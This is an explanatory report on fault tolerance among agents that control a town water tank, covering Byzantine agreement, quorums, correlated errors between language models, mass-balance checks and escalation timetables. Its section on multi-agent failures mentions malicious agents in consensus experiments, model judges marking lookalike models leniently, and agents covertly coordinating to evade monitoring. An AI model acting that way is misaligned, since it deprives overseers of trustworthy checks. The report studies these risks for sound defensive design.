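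In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* Byzantine faults, so four for one fault and seven for two. If a smaller group could tolerate *f* faults, we could split its members among three computers, with at most *f* on each. One faulty computer would then corrupt at most *f* members, so the three computers could tolerate one fault, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues show that approximate agreement requires just as many loyal members, even if generals only need to attack within ten minutes of one another.

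Tolerating more faults takes many more messages. Four members need two rounds and nine messages to pass on a single value despite one fault. Seven members need three rounds and 156 messages to do so despite two faults, which would be a lot for a slow radio link.

Three agents are enough to reach agreement despite one fault if they use *signed messages*. A signature is a code that only the sender can produce and everyone else can check. If the tank agent signs "low" for one receiver and "high" for the other, the two receivers exchange the signed messages and see the contradiction. Since only the tank agent could have signed them, both receivers know that it is faulty and apply the same prearranged rule. A faulty supervising agent can't invent a signed "high" either. Each message also needs a number so that a faulty agent can't resend yesterday's signed "high" as a new message.

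Signatures also make broken links less damaging. Without them, receivers can't tell a dead link between two members from a dead member, so the link counts as one of the *f* faults the group can tolerate. With signatures, the message can travel by another path. But a signature only proves who sent a value, not that the value is correct, and a working tank agent will sign a wrong reading from a stuck gauge.

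### What agreement needs from the clock

All these procedures assume that a receiver can tell when a message is missing. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) drops that assumption and proves that if messages and computing steps can take arbitrarily long, and even one member of a group may stop without warning, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the group reaches a decision. This holds even if the network never loses a message and no member sends a false one.

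As with heartbeats, the other members cannot tell a stopped member from a slow one. If they wait for it, they may wait forever, but if they go ahead, it may still be running and have decided differently. The proof shows that the group can always start in a state where either decision is possible, and that an unlucky order of steps and message deliveries can then postpone the decision indefinitely.

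This rules out a guarantee, but groups can still agree in practice. Fischer and colleagues concluded that designers need either realistic assumptions about timing or less strict requirements, such as reaching a decision with probability 1 but with no deadline. They also gave a procedure that always reaches agreement if more than half the members are working at the start and none fails while it runs.

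One way around the result is to assume a maximum message delay. Lamport and his co-authors count each deadline from the time of sending, as Chen and colleagues later did for heartbeats, and allow for the difference between the two clocks. If the tank's radio link delivers within 20 seconds and the clocks agree to within one second, a report due to be sent at 02:20:00 counts as missing if it has not arrived by 02:20:21. If congestion delays the report by ten minutes, the other agents treat a healthy tank agent as faulty. A group of four that can tolerate one fault then cannot tolerate a real one.

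The other way is to separate correctness from speed. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, such systems usually aim to prevent contradictory decisions with up to *f* faults, but guarantee progress only when the network is prompt. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presented an influential algorithm for this. Earlier algorithms either assumed a punctual network or were too slow to use. Waiting for the network uses up the tank's time budget, so besides a procedure for agreeing, the agents need a deadline and a default action if they miss it.

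### Quorums and a broken link

A *quorum* is the number of members that must agree before the group acts. If members can stop but never send false values, a majority is enough, such as two out of three. Any two majorities share at least one member, and since that member doesn't vote both ways, the group can't approve opposite actions.

With Byzantine faults the shared member might be the faulty one and vote for both. In a group of 3*f* + 1, the quorum is therefore 2*f* + 1, and any two quorums share at least

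2(2*f* + 1) − (3*f* + 1) = *f* + 1

members. At most *f* of them are faulty, so at least one works. For four agents the quorum is three.

Suppose one link fails among the three tank agents. If it is the link between the tank agent and the supervising agent, the pump agent can still reach both and relay their messages. No agent is cut off, but messages should carry signatures because they all now go through the pump agent.

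If the radio at the tank fails instead, the tank agent can't reach the other two. The pump agent and the supervising agent still form a majority, so the quorum rule allows them, but not the tank agent, to make decisions. Only the tank agent has a gauge, though, so the other two would decide without current readings from the tank.

When a network failure splits a group of controllers, they can wait until the link returns, or one side can act on incomplete information. If both sides act, they may do opposite things. Database designers know this dilemma as the CAP theorem. A bank can resolve it by refusing payments for an hour, but a waterworks can't pause the town's demand, so waiting also affects the water supply.

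Suppose the last good gauge reading was 1,200 m³ at 02:00, a flow meter at the pumping station confirms that the pumps deliver 400 m³ an hour when on, and the town draws between 150 and 300 m³ an hour. Each hour without a gauge reading adds 150 m³ to the uncertainty about the volume. The safe band, from the fire reserve at 600 m³ to overflow at 2,000 m³, is 1,400 m³ wide. By switching the pumps to keep the middle of the uncertain range near 1,300 m³, the two agents can keep the tank within its limits for about nine hours and twenty minutes. Demand would probably exceed the assumed range sooner, when people wake up.

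A larger group doesn't always do better, because the location of its members also matters. Suppose the town adds a logging agent so that the group can tolerate a Byzantine fault, and installs it next to the tank agent. If the radio then fails, the group splits into two pairs, neither with the required three votes, so no agent may act.

### Byzantine faults in spacecraft and aircraft

Engineers long doubted that Byzantine faults happened outside theory. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) responds with cases from real equipment, including a series of incidents that almost grounded a type of airliner. It defines a Byzantine fault as any fault that "presents different symptoms to different observers", which avoids the idea of traitors and gives technicians something to look for.

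On 13 May 2008, a space shuttle was loading fuel when one of its four main computers began to disagree with the other three. According to NASA's *System Agreement Failures*, a second computer stopped agreeing with the others three seconds later, and the launch team had to stop the countdown. During troubleshooting, the last two computers also began to disagree, so that no two of the four agreed.

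All four computers were healthy, but a diode had cracked in a unit that sent them data. The crack weakened some of the signals, and because the computers' receivers differed slightly in sensitivity, some could read bits that others missed. As the crack widened, fewer computers could read the message. Four computers were enough to tolerate this kind of fault, but the designers had not written the software to handle it. In the laboratory, a related earlier fault, a wrong resistor on a data line, had split the computers into two disagreeing pairs.

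The same collection includes a test of TTP/C, a data link for cars that aircraft makers also adopted. If the group splits, any member that finds itself in a minority must stop transmitting. Researchers bombarded a TTP/C chip with heavy ions to cause random errors. In some runs the damaged chip sent its messages slightly too early, so members with fast clocks accepted them and members with slow clocks rejected them, which split the group. When the damaged chip was in the majority, or restarted after a failure, the rule did not stop it, and it kept dividing the other members until the system failed. Later versions of the chip have more protection against such errors.

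Even a sensible rule for combining measurements can make controllers disagree. A common method takes the middle of three readings and ignores any reading too far from the last result. Suppose that three working gauges on the tank read 1,080, about 1,100 and 1,120 m³, that waves make the middle reading fluctuate, and that the limit is 25 m³. A controller that samples the middle gauge at 1,094 rejects the highest gauge, which is 26 m³ away. Another that samples it at 1,106 rejects the lowest. Each controller now treats a different working gauge as broken. NASA notes that this disagreement can persist and later lead the controllers to select different values.

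Driscoll's slides, *Murphy Was an Optimist*, warn against designs in which members vote one another out, because a single Byzantine fault can make healthy members expel other healthy members. He considers it safer to build a controller from two halves that check each other, and to have it shut itself down when they differ.

Shutting down can itself be dangerous if every controller does it at once. On 14 June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 shut down as it landed at Taipei. *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?* (Daniels, 2022) attributes this to the Byzantine generals problem. The spoilers, automatic brakes and thrust reversers failed to operate, according to *A real-world Byzantine failure*, a mailing-list post on the Taiwanese investigators' final report. The aircraft stopped about ten metres before the end of the runway.

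### Experiments with language-model agents

The theorems assume that every working member follows its procedure exactly. An agent built on a language model may instead decide what to send by reading the others' messages, and researchers have recently begun testing whether groups of such agents can agree.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) describes the simplest test. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In each round it proposes a number and gives a reason, sees everyone else's proposals, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeds if all honest agents then hold the same number and one of them started with it. No agent has a reason to prefer one number over another.

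In 600 games with no faulty agents, groups succeeded 41.6% of the time. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of games and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of games and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. Warning Qwen3-14B in its instructions that malicious agents might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although there were none.

The team then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones and ran 25 games for each setting. Even one malicious agent sharply reduced the success rate. The groups rarely settled on a bad number and mostly ran out of rounds without a decision. In the tank example, the agents would still be talking as the water level fell.

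The task was easier than the one in the theorems, because a malicious agent had to send the same message to everyone. All honest agents saw the same list of numbers, so a few lines of ordinary code that picked the median would have given them the same value in one round. The failures came from having the agents reach agreement through conversation instead.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested what happens when ordinary code does part of the work. They gave a similar task to 15 honest agents, all running the small model Llama-3.2-3B, and added malicious agents that pushed the numbers towards the extremes. A group with 15 honest agents can in theory tolerate up to seven malicious ones. With two malicious agents, the agents agreed in 40% of games when given 10 rounds, 70% when given 20 and 20% when given 30, with ten games played at each length. With six malicious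 agents, they never agreed, however many rounds they had.

The researchers then put a filter in front of each honest agent. If up to *f* members are expected to be faulty, the filter removes the *f* highest and *f* lowest numbers and passes the rest to the model. Agreement rose to about 100%. It stayed at 100% when the filter allowed for six malicious agents but only four, two or none were present, while unfiltered groups reached 20%, 30% and 60%, respectively. These last figures are rough because they rest on ten games each, but the gap is too large to be chance.

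The filter worked even with more malicious agents than the theory allows, but Anand and Pappas explain why this isn't reassuring. Their attackers didn't know about the filter and proposed extreme numbers, which it removes. An attacker that proposed plausible numbers could get past it. On a network where not every agent could reach every other, the filter added little because the agents already agreed most of the time.

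*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of seven language-model agents performed well with six faulty members. This seems to contradict the 3*f* + 1 rule, but the scores measured whether the groups answered questions correctly. Each task had ten questions, chosen because strong models got them right and weak ones didn't. When every agent was connected to every other, the groups got 90% of the maths questions and 80% of the safety questions right. With a malicious agent at the centre of a star-shaped network, the safety score fell to 10%.

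An agent can solve a maths problem itself and ignore six other agents that are wrong. A supervising agent cannot calculate the level of a tank this way and depends on what others report, so the limit on how many agents can be faulty applies.

Having one agent, the leader, propose an answer for the others to vote on also has weaknesses. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes two. A faulty leader forces the group to start again with a new one, so several faulty leaders in a row can badly delay a decision, and a majority may accept a poor answer from a weak leader. In the paper's alternative, several agents propose answers, several others score them, and the scores are combined using a kind of median that a faulty minority can't shift far.

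All these experiments used simulated groups that played games or answered questions, and the two on agreement used models far smaller than the strongest of 2026. Better models may well agree more often, but it still makes sense for conventional code to do the voting and arithmetic, and for the language model to interpret the result, such as whether a falling level suggests stopped pumps or a burst main.

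### Faults that the count leaves out

The 3*f* + 1 rule protects a group only if the estimate of *f*, the maximum number of faulty members, is not too low. A group of four can tolerate one faulty member, but it is unprotected if the same cause makes two fail. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (muratbuffalo, 2020), a commentary on Castro and Liskov's algorithm, discusses the usual remedy, which is to have different teams write separate versions of the software so that one error affects less than a third of the members. Separate versions can still fail together because developers tend to make similar mistakes.

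Copies of one language model have even less protection. If the four agents at the waterworks all run the same model, an input that misleads it can make all four faulty at once, and they will probably vote unanimously.

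## When agents confirm each other's errors

A unanimous vote by four copies of one model may be no stronger evidence than a single vote. Two checkers give *independent evidence* about a fault if the second is no more likely to miss it when the first has missed it. If the second misses every fault the first misses, its report is only *repetition*, however confident it sounds. Agreement alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, because accurate checkers usually agree by both being right. The sign of repetition is that the checkers make errors on the same occasions.

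### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose the supervising agent sometimes asks a checker whether the pumps are working, and on those nights the pumps have a fault 10% of the time. The checker reads the available data and reports "normal" or "fault". It wrongly reports "normal" in 5% of the faults, and rightly reports "normal" on 95% of the nights without one. Over 20,000 such nights, the reports narrow down the possibilities like this:

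| Reports so far | Nights with a fault | Nights without | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 18,000 | 10% |
| One "normal" | 100 | 17,100 | 0.58% |
| A second, independent "normal" | 5 | 16,245 | 0.03% |
| A second "normal" that copies the first | 100 | 17,100 | 0.58% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds, which start at 1 to 9 for a fault. A "normal" report is 19 times as likely without a fault as with one (95% ÷ 5%), so it cuts the odds to 1 to 171, and a second independent report cuts them to 1 to 3,249. A supervising agent that counts a copy of the first report as a second independent one underestimates the probability of a fault by a factor of about 19.

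### When checkers share part of their errors

Most pairs of checkers are neither fully independent nor exact copies. Reliability engineers often describe them with the *beta-factor model*. Each checker misses a fault with probability *q*, and a share β of those misses comes from a cause that affects both checkers at once. Both miss the same fault if the common cause occurs, or if each happens to miss it for a reason of its own:

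*joint miss rate = βq + ((1 − β)q)²*

If each checker misses 5% of faults and 20% of those misses are shared, both miss the same fault 0.2 × 0.05 + (0.8 × 0.05)², or 1.16%, of the time, compared with 0.25% for two independent checkers. If their false alarms are still independent, the chance of a fault after both report "normal" rises from 0.03% to 0.14%.

The common cause accounts for 1 percentage point of the 1.16% joint miss rate. A third checker with the same weakness would lower the rate only to about 1.01%, and adding more checkers could never bring it below 1%. FirstEnergy's backup computer in 2003 was the extreme case, with β close to 1, because it ran the same stuck program as the main server.

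Designers rarely have a measured value for β. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very high reliability life-critical software needs. The tank has the same problem on a smaller scale. Of 1,000 real faults, two independent checkers would both miss two or three, and the pair with the shared weakness would both miss about twelve. A town with ten pump faults a year would need a century to tell the pairs apart, so its engineers have to estimate β from what the checkers have in common.

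| What the agents share | How it could mislead them at the tank |
|---|---|
| A sensor | The level gauge sticks at 1,200 m³, and all three agents read it |
| A model or its training data | Every agent takes the falling level for ordinary evening demand |
| A prompt or other context | All instructions give the pumps' output as 400 m³ an hour, but the town has since fitted smaller pumps |
| One another's conclusions | The tank agent copies "pumps on" from the pump agent's report, and the supervising agent counts two sources |
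| Deference to a majority | The tank agent sees the level fall but changes its report because the other two report "normal" |

Agents that share a sensor, model or prompt can fail together even if they never exchange a message. Copying and deference arise only when agents communicate, so agents that each pass every test alone can still repeat or defer to one another's errors when they work together.

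### Programs written separately that failed together

In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program and the versions vote. Its predicted benefit was based on the assumption that the versions fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss them. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran each program that passed 200 random test cases on a million more and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

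Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. Given the failure rates that Knight and Leveson list, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases if their failures had been independent. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program, and the common faults occurred at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Others tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of 0 degrees, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson attribute these errors to the programmers' incomplete understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification.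 The programmers had also named surprisingly similar parts of the task as the hardest.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements. Their experiment tested only one problem, and they concluded that voting may add less reliability than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

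Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. Using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, they produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 trial cases. In the main test, two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Of 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs, so changing the language often made no difference. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

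The team then formed every possible group of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and Ron and colleagues conclude that the method is useful despite the correlated failures. But about a third of the trios still failed, on average in 416 cases each and never in more than 419. Voting removed the errors that only one program made, including those of a program that failed more than 10,000 times, but it had almost no effect on the error that many programs shared.

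In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much voting among programs improves reliability, compared with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems. Voting among groups of five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independence would have given. Groups of three achieved 43%, and groups from a single model less than 30%. The choice of model affected the result far more than the programming language or the style of prompt. At the waterworks, giving four copies of one model differently worded instructions would probably help less than using different models. A utility that has one coding agent write both the pump program and the program that checks it should expect some mistakes to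 appear in both.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the models matched 60% of the time, compared with a third for random picks. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

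When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also matched more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong.

Better models may not solve this problem. Suppose that new models cut each checker's miss rate from 5% to 2%, but that the share of misses common to both checkers rises from 20% to 60%. By the beta-factor formula, both would then miss the same fault 1.2% of the time, about as often as the old pair, and the second checker would add little to the first.

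Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. For checkers that answer only yes or no, it comes down to

*similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)*

Two independent checkers that are each right 90% of the time should agree in 82% of cases, because both will be right in 81% and both wrong in 1%. If two checkers with this accuracy agree in 91% of cases, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. A similarity of 0 means they agree no more often than independent checkers would, and 1 means they always agree. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two sets of difficult questions and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Their preliminary analysis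 of the cause suggests that using a different type of architecture may not be enough to change this.

Kim and colleagues also studied models that judge other models, which is close to the supervising agent's job. Nine judges marked the answers of 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model had answered more of the same questions correctly in multiple-choice form. The researchers explain that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. A supervising agent that runs on the same model as the tank agent is therefore likely to judge the tank agent's reports leniently.

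Adding more models to the vote doesn't reliably help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote can't identify which one. The vote probably did worse than the best model partly because weak models outvoted strong ones, not only because of correlated errors.

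All these figures come from exam questions, where many models can pick the same tempting wrong option. This report has no such measurement for models that read pump and level data, so β for a waterworks could be lower or higher. Given these results, though, using two different vendors is a weak reason to assume a low β.

### How discussion can spread an error

An agent that gives way to the majority may reason correctly but miscount the evidence. Suppose the pump agent reports "normal" because it has seen only its own start command. The supervising agent reads this and reports "normal" too. The tank agent's own data, with the same 5% error rates as before, point to a fault, but the agent sees two reports of "normal".

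If the tank agent treats all the evidence as independent, its own reading multiplies the odds of a fault by 19 and each "normal" report divides them by 19. The odds go from 1 to 9 down to 1 to 171, so it concludes that a fault is very unlikely and also reports "normal". But the supervising agent's report was a copy of the pump agent's and should not have counted. Without it, the tank agent's reading and the pump agent's report cancel out, and the chance of a fault is still 10%. Anyone who then treats the three "normal" reports as independent gets a chance of about 0.002%, even though the third came from the only agent with evidence of a fault.

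*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases of something similar among language-model agents. In one, agents criticised one another's answers, and a correct minority view gave way to the majority. The paper connects this pattern to work by Wynn and colleagues from 2025. In another, agents worked one after the other, and the later ones stated a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had solid evidence. In the third, the agents drifted towards a middle value. At the tank, that could mean settling on 900 m³ because one report gives 600 and another 1,200, although no gauge has ever shown 900. These individual cases illustrate how discussion can go wrong, but not how often it does.

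*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies such failures more systematically, but it covers only multi-round discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often discussion corrects a group's error. The paper also warns that superficial monitoring could make an unreliable group of agents appear more trustworthy than it is.

Weak checks are common in these systems. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 records of agents at work in seven software frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types. Incorrect verification made up 9.1% of the failures, and missing or incomplete verification 8.2%. Many of the systems had an agent assigned to verify the result, but its checks were often superficial. When the researchers added a check against the task's overall objective, success improved by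 15.6%. A checker at the waterworks should similarly test whether water is entering the tank rather than whether the pump agent's report is complete and well formed.

Agents may also agree because they are pursuing a goal that nobody set. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) includes covert coordination to evade monitoring among its failures of concern.

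### Checks that do not share the error

The most direct remedy is a second sensor that relies on a different physical measurement. A second gauge of the same make, mounted beside the first, can freeze in the same cold spell or lose the same power supply. A pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank estimates the level from the weight of the water, while an ultrasonic gauge at the top times an echo from the surface, so ice or foam that disrupts one may not affect the other. The benefit shrinks if both send their readings through the same radio, or if the same technician calibrated both against the same wrong mark.

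Agents can also pass on raw data with their conclusions, as the tank agent did in its 02:20 report. But a supervising agent that runs the same model as the sender may misread the data in the same way, or simply adopt the conclusion presented with it. The on-call operator may do the same, and if she learns only that three agents agree, her confirmation adds almost nothing.

Agents can avoid copying one another if they *judge before they see one another's answers*. An ordinary program sends each agent the same question and releases the verdicts only when all have arrived or a deadline has passed. Each agent may then change its mind, but the program keeps the original verdict and records which new reading prompted the change. Only the original verdicts count as separate evidence. If an agent drops its dissent without citing a new reading, the record shows it, and the supervising agent can treat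 the matter as an open question. The procedure takes seconds and still lets an agent share a reading that the others lack. But it doesn't protect against errors from a shared sensor or model, which can lead agents to the same mistake even when they judge separately.

A *mass-balance check* relies on physics instead. Water doesn't appear or vanish, so the change in the tank's volume must equal what flowed in minus what flowed out. The check needs a flow meter on the inlet and another on the outlet, and it calculates

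*discrepancy = change on the level gauge − (metered inflow − metered outflow)*

Here is what it would find at 02:20 for four faults that began at 02:00, in cubic metres over the 20 minutes:

| What has happened | Level gauge | Inflow | Outflow | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps stopped | −100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Pumps on, main burst beyond the outlet meter | −100 | 133 | 233 | 0 |
| Pumps on, tank leaking | −100 | 133 | 100 | −133 |
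| Pumps stopped, level gauge stuck | 0 | 0 | 100 | +100 |

The level gauge gives the same reading in the first three cases, even though they need different repairs. The two meters distinguish the stopped pumps from the burst main, and the discrepancy reveals the leak. In the last case, anyone relying on the gauge alone would be reassured, but its reading is inconsistent with the balance. A closed inlet valve would still look like stopped pumps.

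The check also takes time, because no instrument is exact. If each flow meter is accurate to 2% and the level gauge to 10 m³, measurement errors could explain a discrepancy of up to 20 m³ plus 14 m³ for every hour while the pumps run. A stuck gauge adds 100 m³ an hour to the discrepancy, which exceeds the possible measurement error after about 14 minutes. With the pumps off, this takes about four minutes, because the level should then be falling much faster.

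If the town draws 390 m³ an hour while the pumps deliver 400, the true level hardly moves, and a stuck gauge can go unnoticed. A controller with permission could test the gauge by switching the pumps off for five minutes. The volume should fall by about 33 m³, so if the gauge doesn't move, it is probably stuck. Even then, the controller can't be certain which instrument is wrong.

Finally, the town can use a *checker without AI*. It may be a short program that compares the discrepancy with a limit, or a float switch that closes when the water drops below a certain height. Neither shares training data with the agents, and neither changes its output because others disagree. An engineer can also fully test a float switch in an afternoon.

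However, a simple checker covers only the faults its designer thought of, and it may detect them late. With the pumps stopped, a float switch at 700 m³ closes 20 minutes before the tank reaches its fire reserve, which is too late for an operator who needs an hour. A switch at 900 m³ leaves exactly an hour, so the town would have to mount it higher, where an ordinary busy evening might trigger it. The checker can also share a human error with the agents. If an engineer puts the old pump output into both the short program and the agents' instructions, the program and the agents will agree on the wrong number.

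### The cost of different checkers

Every remedy in the previous section adds something that can break or raise a false alarm. Knight and Leveson point out that redundancy can lower a system's overall reliability because it adds components. An operator who gets several needless calls a month may start to ignore them.

The effect of a second or third checker on false alarms depends on how the system combines the reports. The table uses the same checkers as before, which each miss 5% of faults and raise a false alarm on 5% of normal nights. Their false alarms are independent throughout.

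| Alarm if | Faults missed, independent checkers | Faults missed, 20% of misses shared | False alarms on normal nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only checker reports a fault | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Either of two does | 0.25% | 1.2% | 9.75% |
| Both of two do | 9.75% | 8.8% | 0.25% |
| At least two of three do | 0.73% | 1.5% | 0.73% |

The objection is right about the simplest design. With one check a night, if the alarm sounded whenever either of two checkers reported a fault, it would wake the operator without cause about three times a month, twice as often as with a single checker. Requiring both to agree would prevent nearly all of these false alarms but miss almost one fault in ten.

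Requiring two out of three checkers to agree does better on both counts, and the third checker has to run only when the other two disagree, which happens on fewer than one night in ten. The extra equipment can also be modest, since the town can reserve it for the few judgements where an error would be dangerous. Knight and Leveson expected industry to do the same with duplicated software.

Two programs are enough when a system can safely stop if their outputs differ. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that control the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differ by more than a set threshold, the system disconnects after a short delay, and backup procedures allow the crew to land safely without it. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control points and signals around Gothenburg, and turned the signals red if the results differed. A town keeps using water when its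 controllers' outputs differ, so stopping them doesn't solve the problem, and a third source is needed to resolve the difference.

At 02:20, that source is the pump motor's current, which doesn't depend on either the level gauge or the pump agent's start command.

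## Escalation: whom to call, when, and what if nobody answers

The pump motor is drawing no current and the pumps have stopped, so the agents need someone who can restart the pumps or find water elsewhere. *Escalation* means passing a problem to a person or system with more authority or a better view of it, and requesting a decision or action by a certain time.

A *notification*, such as the tank agent's report every minute, needs no reply. Industrial alarm standards make a similar distinction. According to exida's *Alarm Management*, a consultancy's summary of them, an alarm goes to the operator and needs a timely response, while information for an engineer or a manager is not an alarm. *Handing over control* goes further than escalation because it changes who may give commands to the equipment. When the tank agent phones the operator at 02:21, it gives her a problem to solve, but the agents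 keep running the equipment until she takes over.

An escalation also needs an owner. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running software agents, advises naming the person or role that owns each decision, because otherwise nobody is accountable for the outcome. At the waterworks, the decision may be whether to buy water from a neighbouring utility, so the town has to settle in advance who can approve it. The tank agent stays responsible for the problem until someone accepts it. If its duty ended when it placed the call, nobody would be responsible while the phone rang.

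### Delivered, acknowledged, understood, acted upon

People often say that they "told" someone about a problem, which can mean any of four things.

| Stage | Evidence at the tank | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | The network confirms that the call or text reached the phone | The phone is in the kitchen and the operator is in bed |
| Acknowledged | She presses a key | She pressed it to stop the ringing and fell asleep again |
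| Understood | She repeats that the pumps are off and the fire reserve goes at 04:00 | She is two hours' drive away |
| Acted upon | The motor current rises, and then the water level does | The pumps stop again ten minutes later |

Alarm systems in control rooms record the second stage as an acknowledgment, which IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) defines as an operator action that confirms recognition of an alarm. The standard treats the return to normal as a separate state, so the plant may still be in trouble after an operator acknowledges an alarm.

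On the evening of 20 December 2025, a power cut left Waymo's driverless cars standing in San Francisco's streets, and the company acknowledged the mayor's reports, cleared the cars and confirmed the fix at separate times. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes the mayor's text messages to the company's chief executive. At 5:46 PM he wrote that a car was keeping a fire truck from an active fire, and he gave the block. She answered his first reports with a thumbs-up emoji, which showed that she had seen them but not whether anyone was moving the cars. At 8:24 PM, after the two had spoken by phone, she wrote that all the locations were clear, and that her teams had cleared them before 7 PM and had said they would inform him. For more than an hour, the mayor had not known that the problem was solved.

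A sender therefore needs a deadline for each stage and a way to check that the stage is complete. Delivery and acknowledgement take seconds to check. To check understanding, the agent can ask the operator to repeat the essential fact, which is harder to do half asleep than pressing a key. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the agent's recommendation, and recording how often they approve something without opening the evidence. The agent can check the last stage without an answer from the operator, because the motor current shows whether the pumps are running.

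### A timetable for the tank

The pumps stopped at 02:00 and the tank will reach its fire reserve at 04:00, so the time budget is two hours. If the town can also get all the water it needs through a link to a neighbouring utility, and the link takes 30 minutes to open, opening must begin by 03:30 or the tank will fall below the reserve before the water arrives.

The town keeps a list of three people, the on-call operator, her deputy and the duty manager, and gives each ten minutes to answer.

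| Time | Minute | Step | If there is no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:21 | 21 | Call the operator | Go on at 02:31 |
| 02:31 | 31 | Call the deputy, and text the operator again | Go on at 02:41 |
| 02:41 | 41 | Call the duty manager | Go on at 02:51 |
| 02:51 | 51 | Warn the neighbouring utility's control room, and repeat all three calls | Keep trying until 03:30 |
| 03:30 | 90 | Start opening the link | |
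| 04:00 | 120 | The link is open, with 600 m³ in the tank | |

Working backwards gives the latest moment at which the calls can begin:

*latest first call = time budget − time for the automatic action − (people × time to answer)*

That is 120 − 30 − 30, or minute 60. The tank agent makes its first call 39 minutes earlier, which leaves time for a slow diagnosis or a lost message.

If the operator answers at the last moment, at 02:31, and needs five minutes to understand the situation and 45 to drive, she arrives at 03:21, nine minutes before the link has to start opening. Under the same assumptions, the deputy arrives at 03:31 and the duty manager at 03:41. By then the link must already be opening, because nobody can be sure that the pumps will restart. Only the operator, who is first on the list, can therefore reliably inspect the pumps before the deadline, but either of the other two can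 approve the link by phone. If the duty manager does so at 02:56, the link is open by 03:26, with 770 m³ still in the tank.

An acknowledgement should stop the calls but leave the action scheduled for 03:30 in place. Only a motor current showing that the pumps are running again, or an explicit decision by someone authorised to make it, can cancel that action. If "I'm on my way" were enough to cancel it and the operator's car then broke down, the town would be worse off than if nobody had answered.

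The deadline also has to depend on the water level. If demand rose to 450 m³ an hour, the full budget would shrink to 80 minutes, and the link would have to start opening at minute 50, before the duty manager's ten minutes were up. The controller can account for this by starting to open the link when the tank holds 600 m³ plus half an hour's demand, which is 750 m³ at the usual rate and 825 m³ at the higher one. This leaves no time to deal with a stuck valve, so it would be sensible to start earlier.

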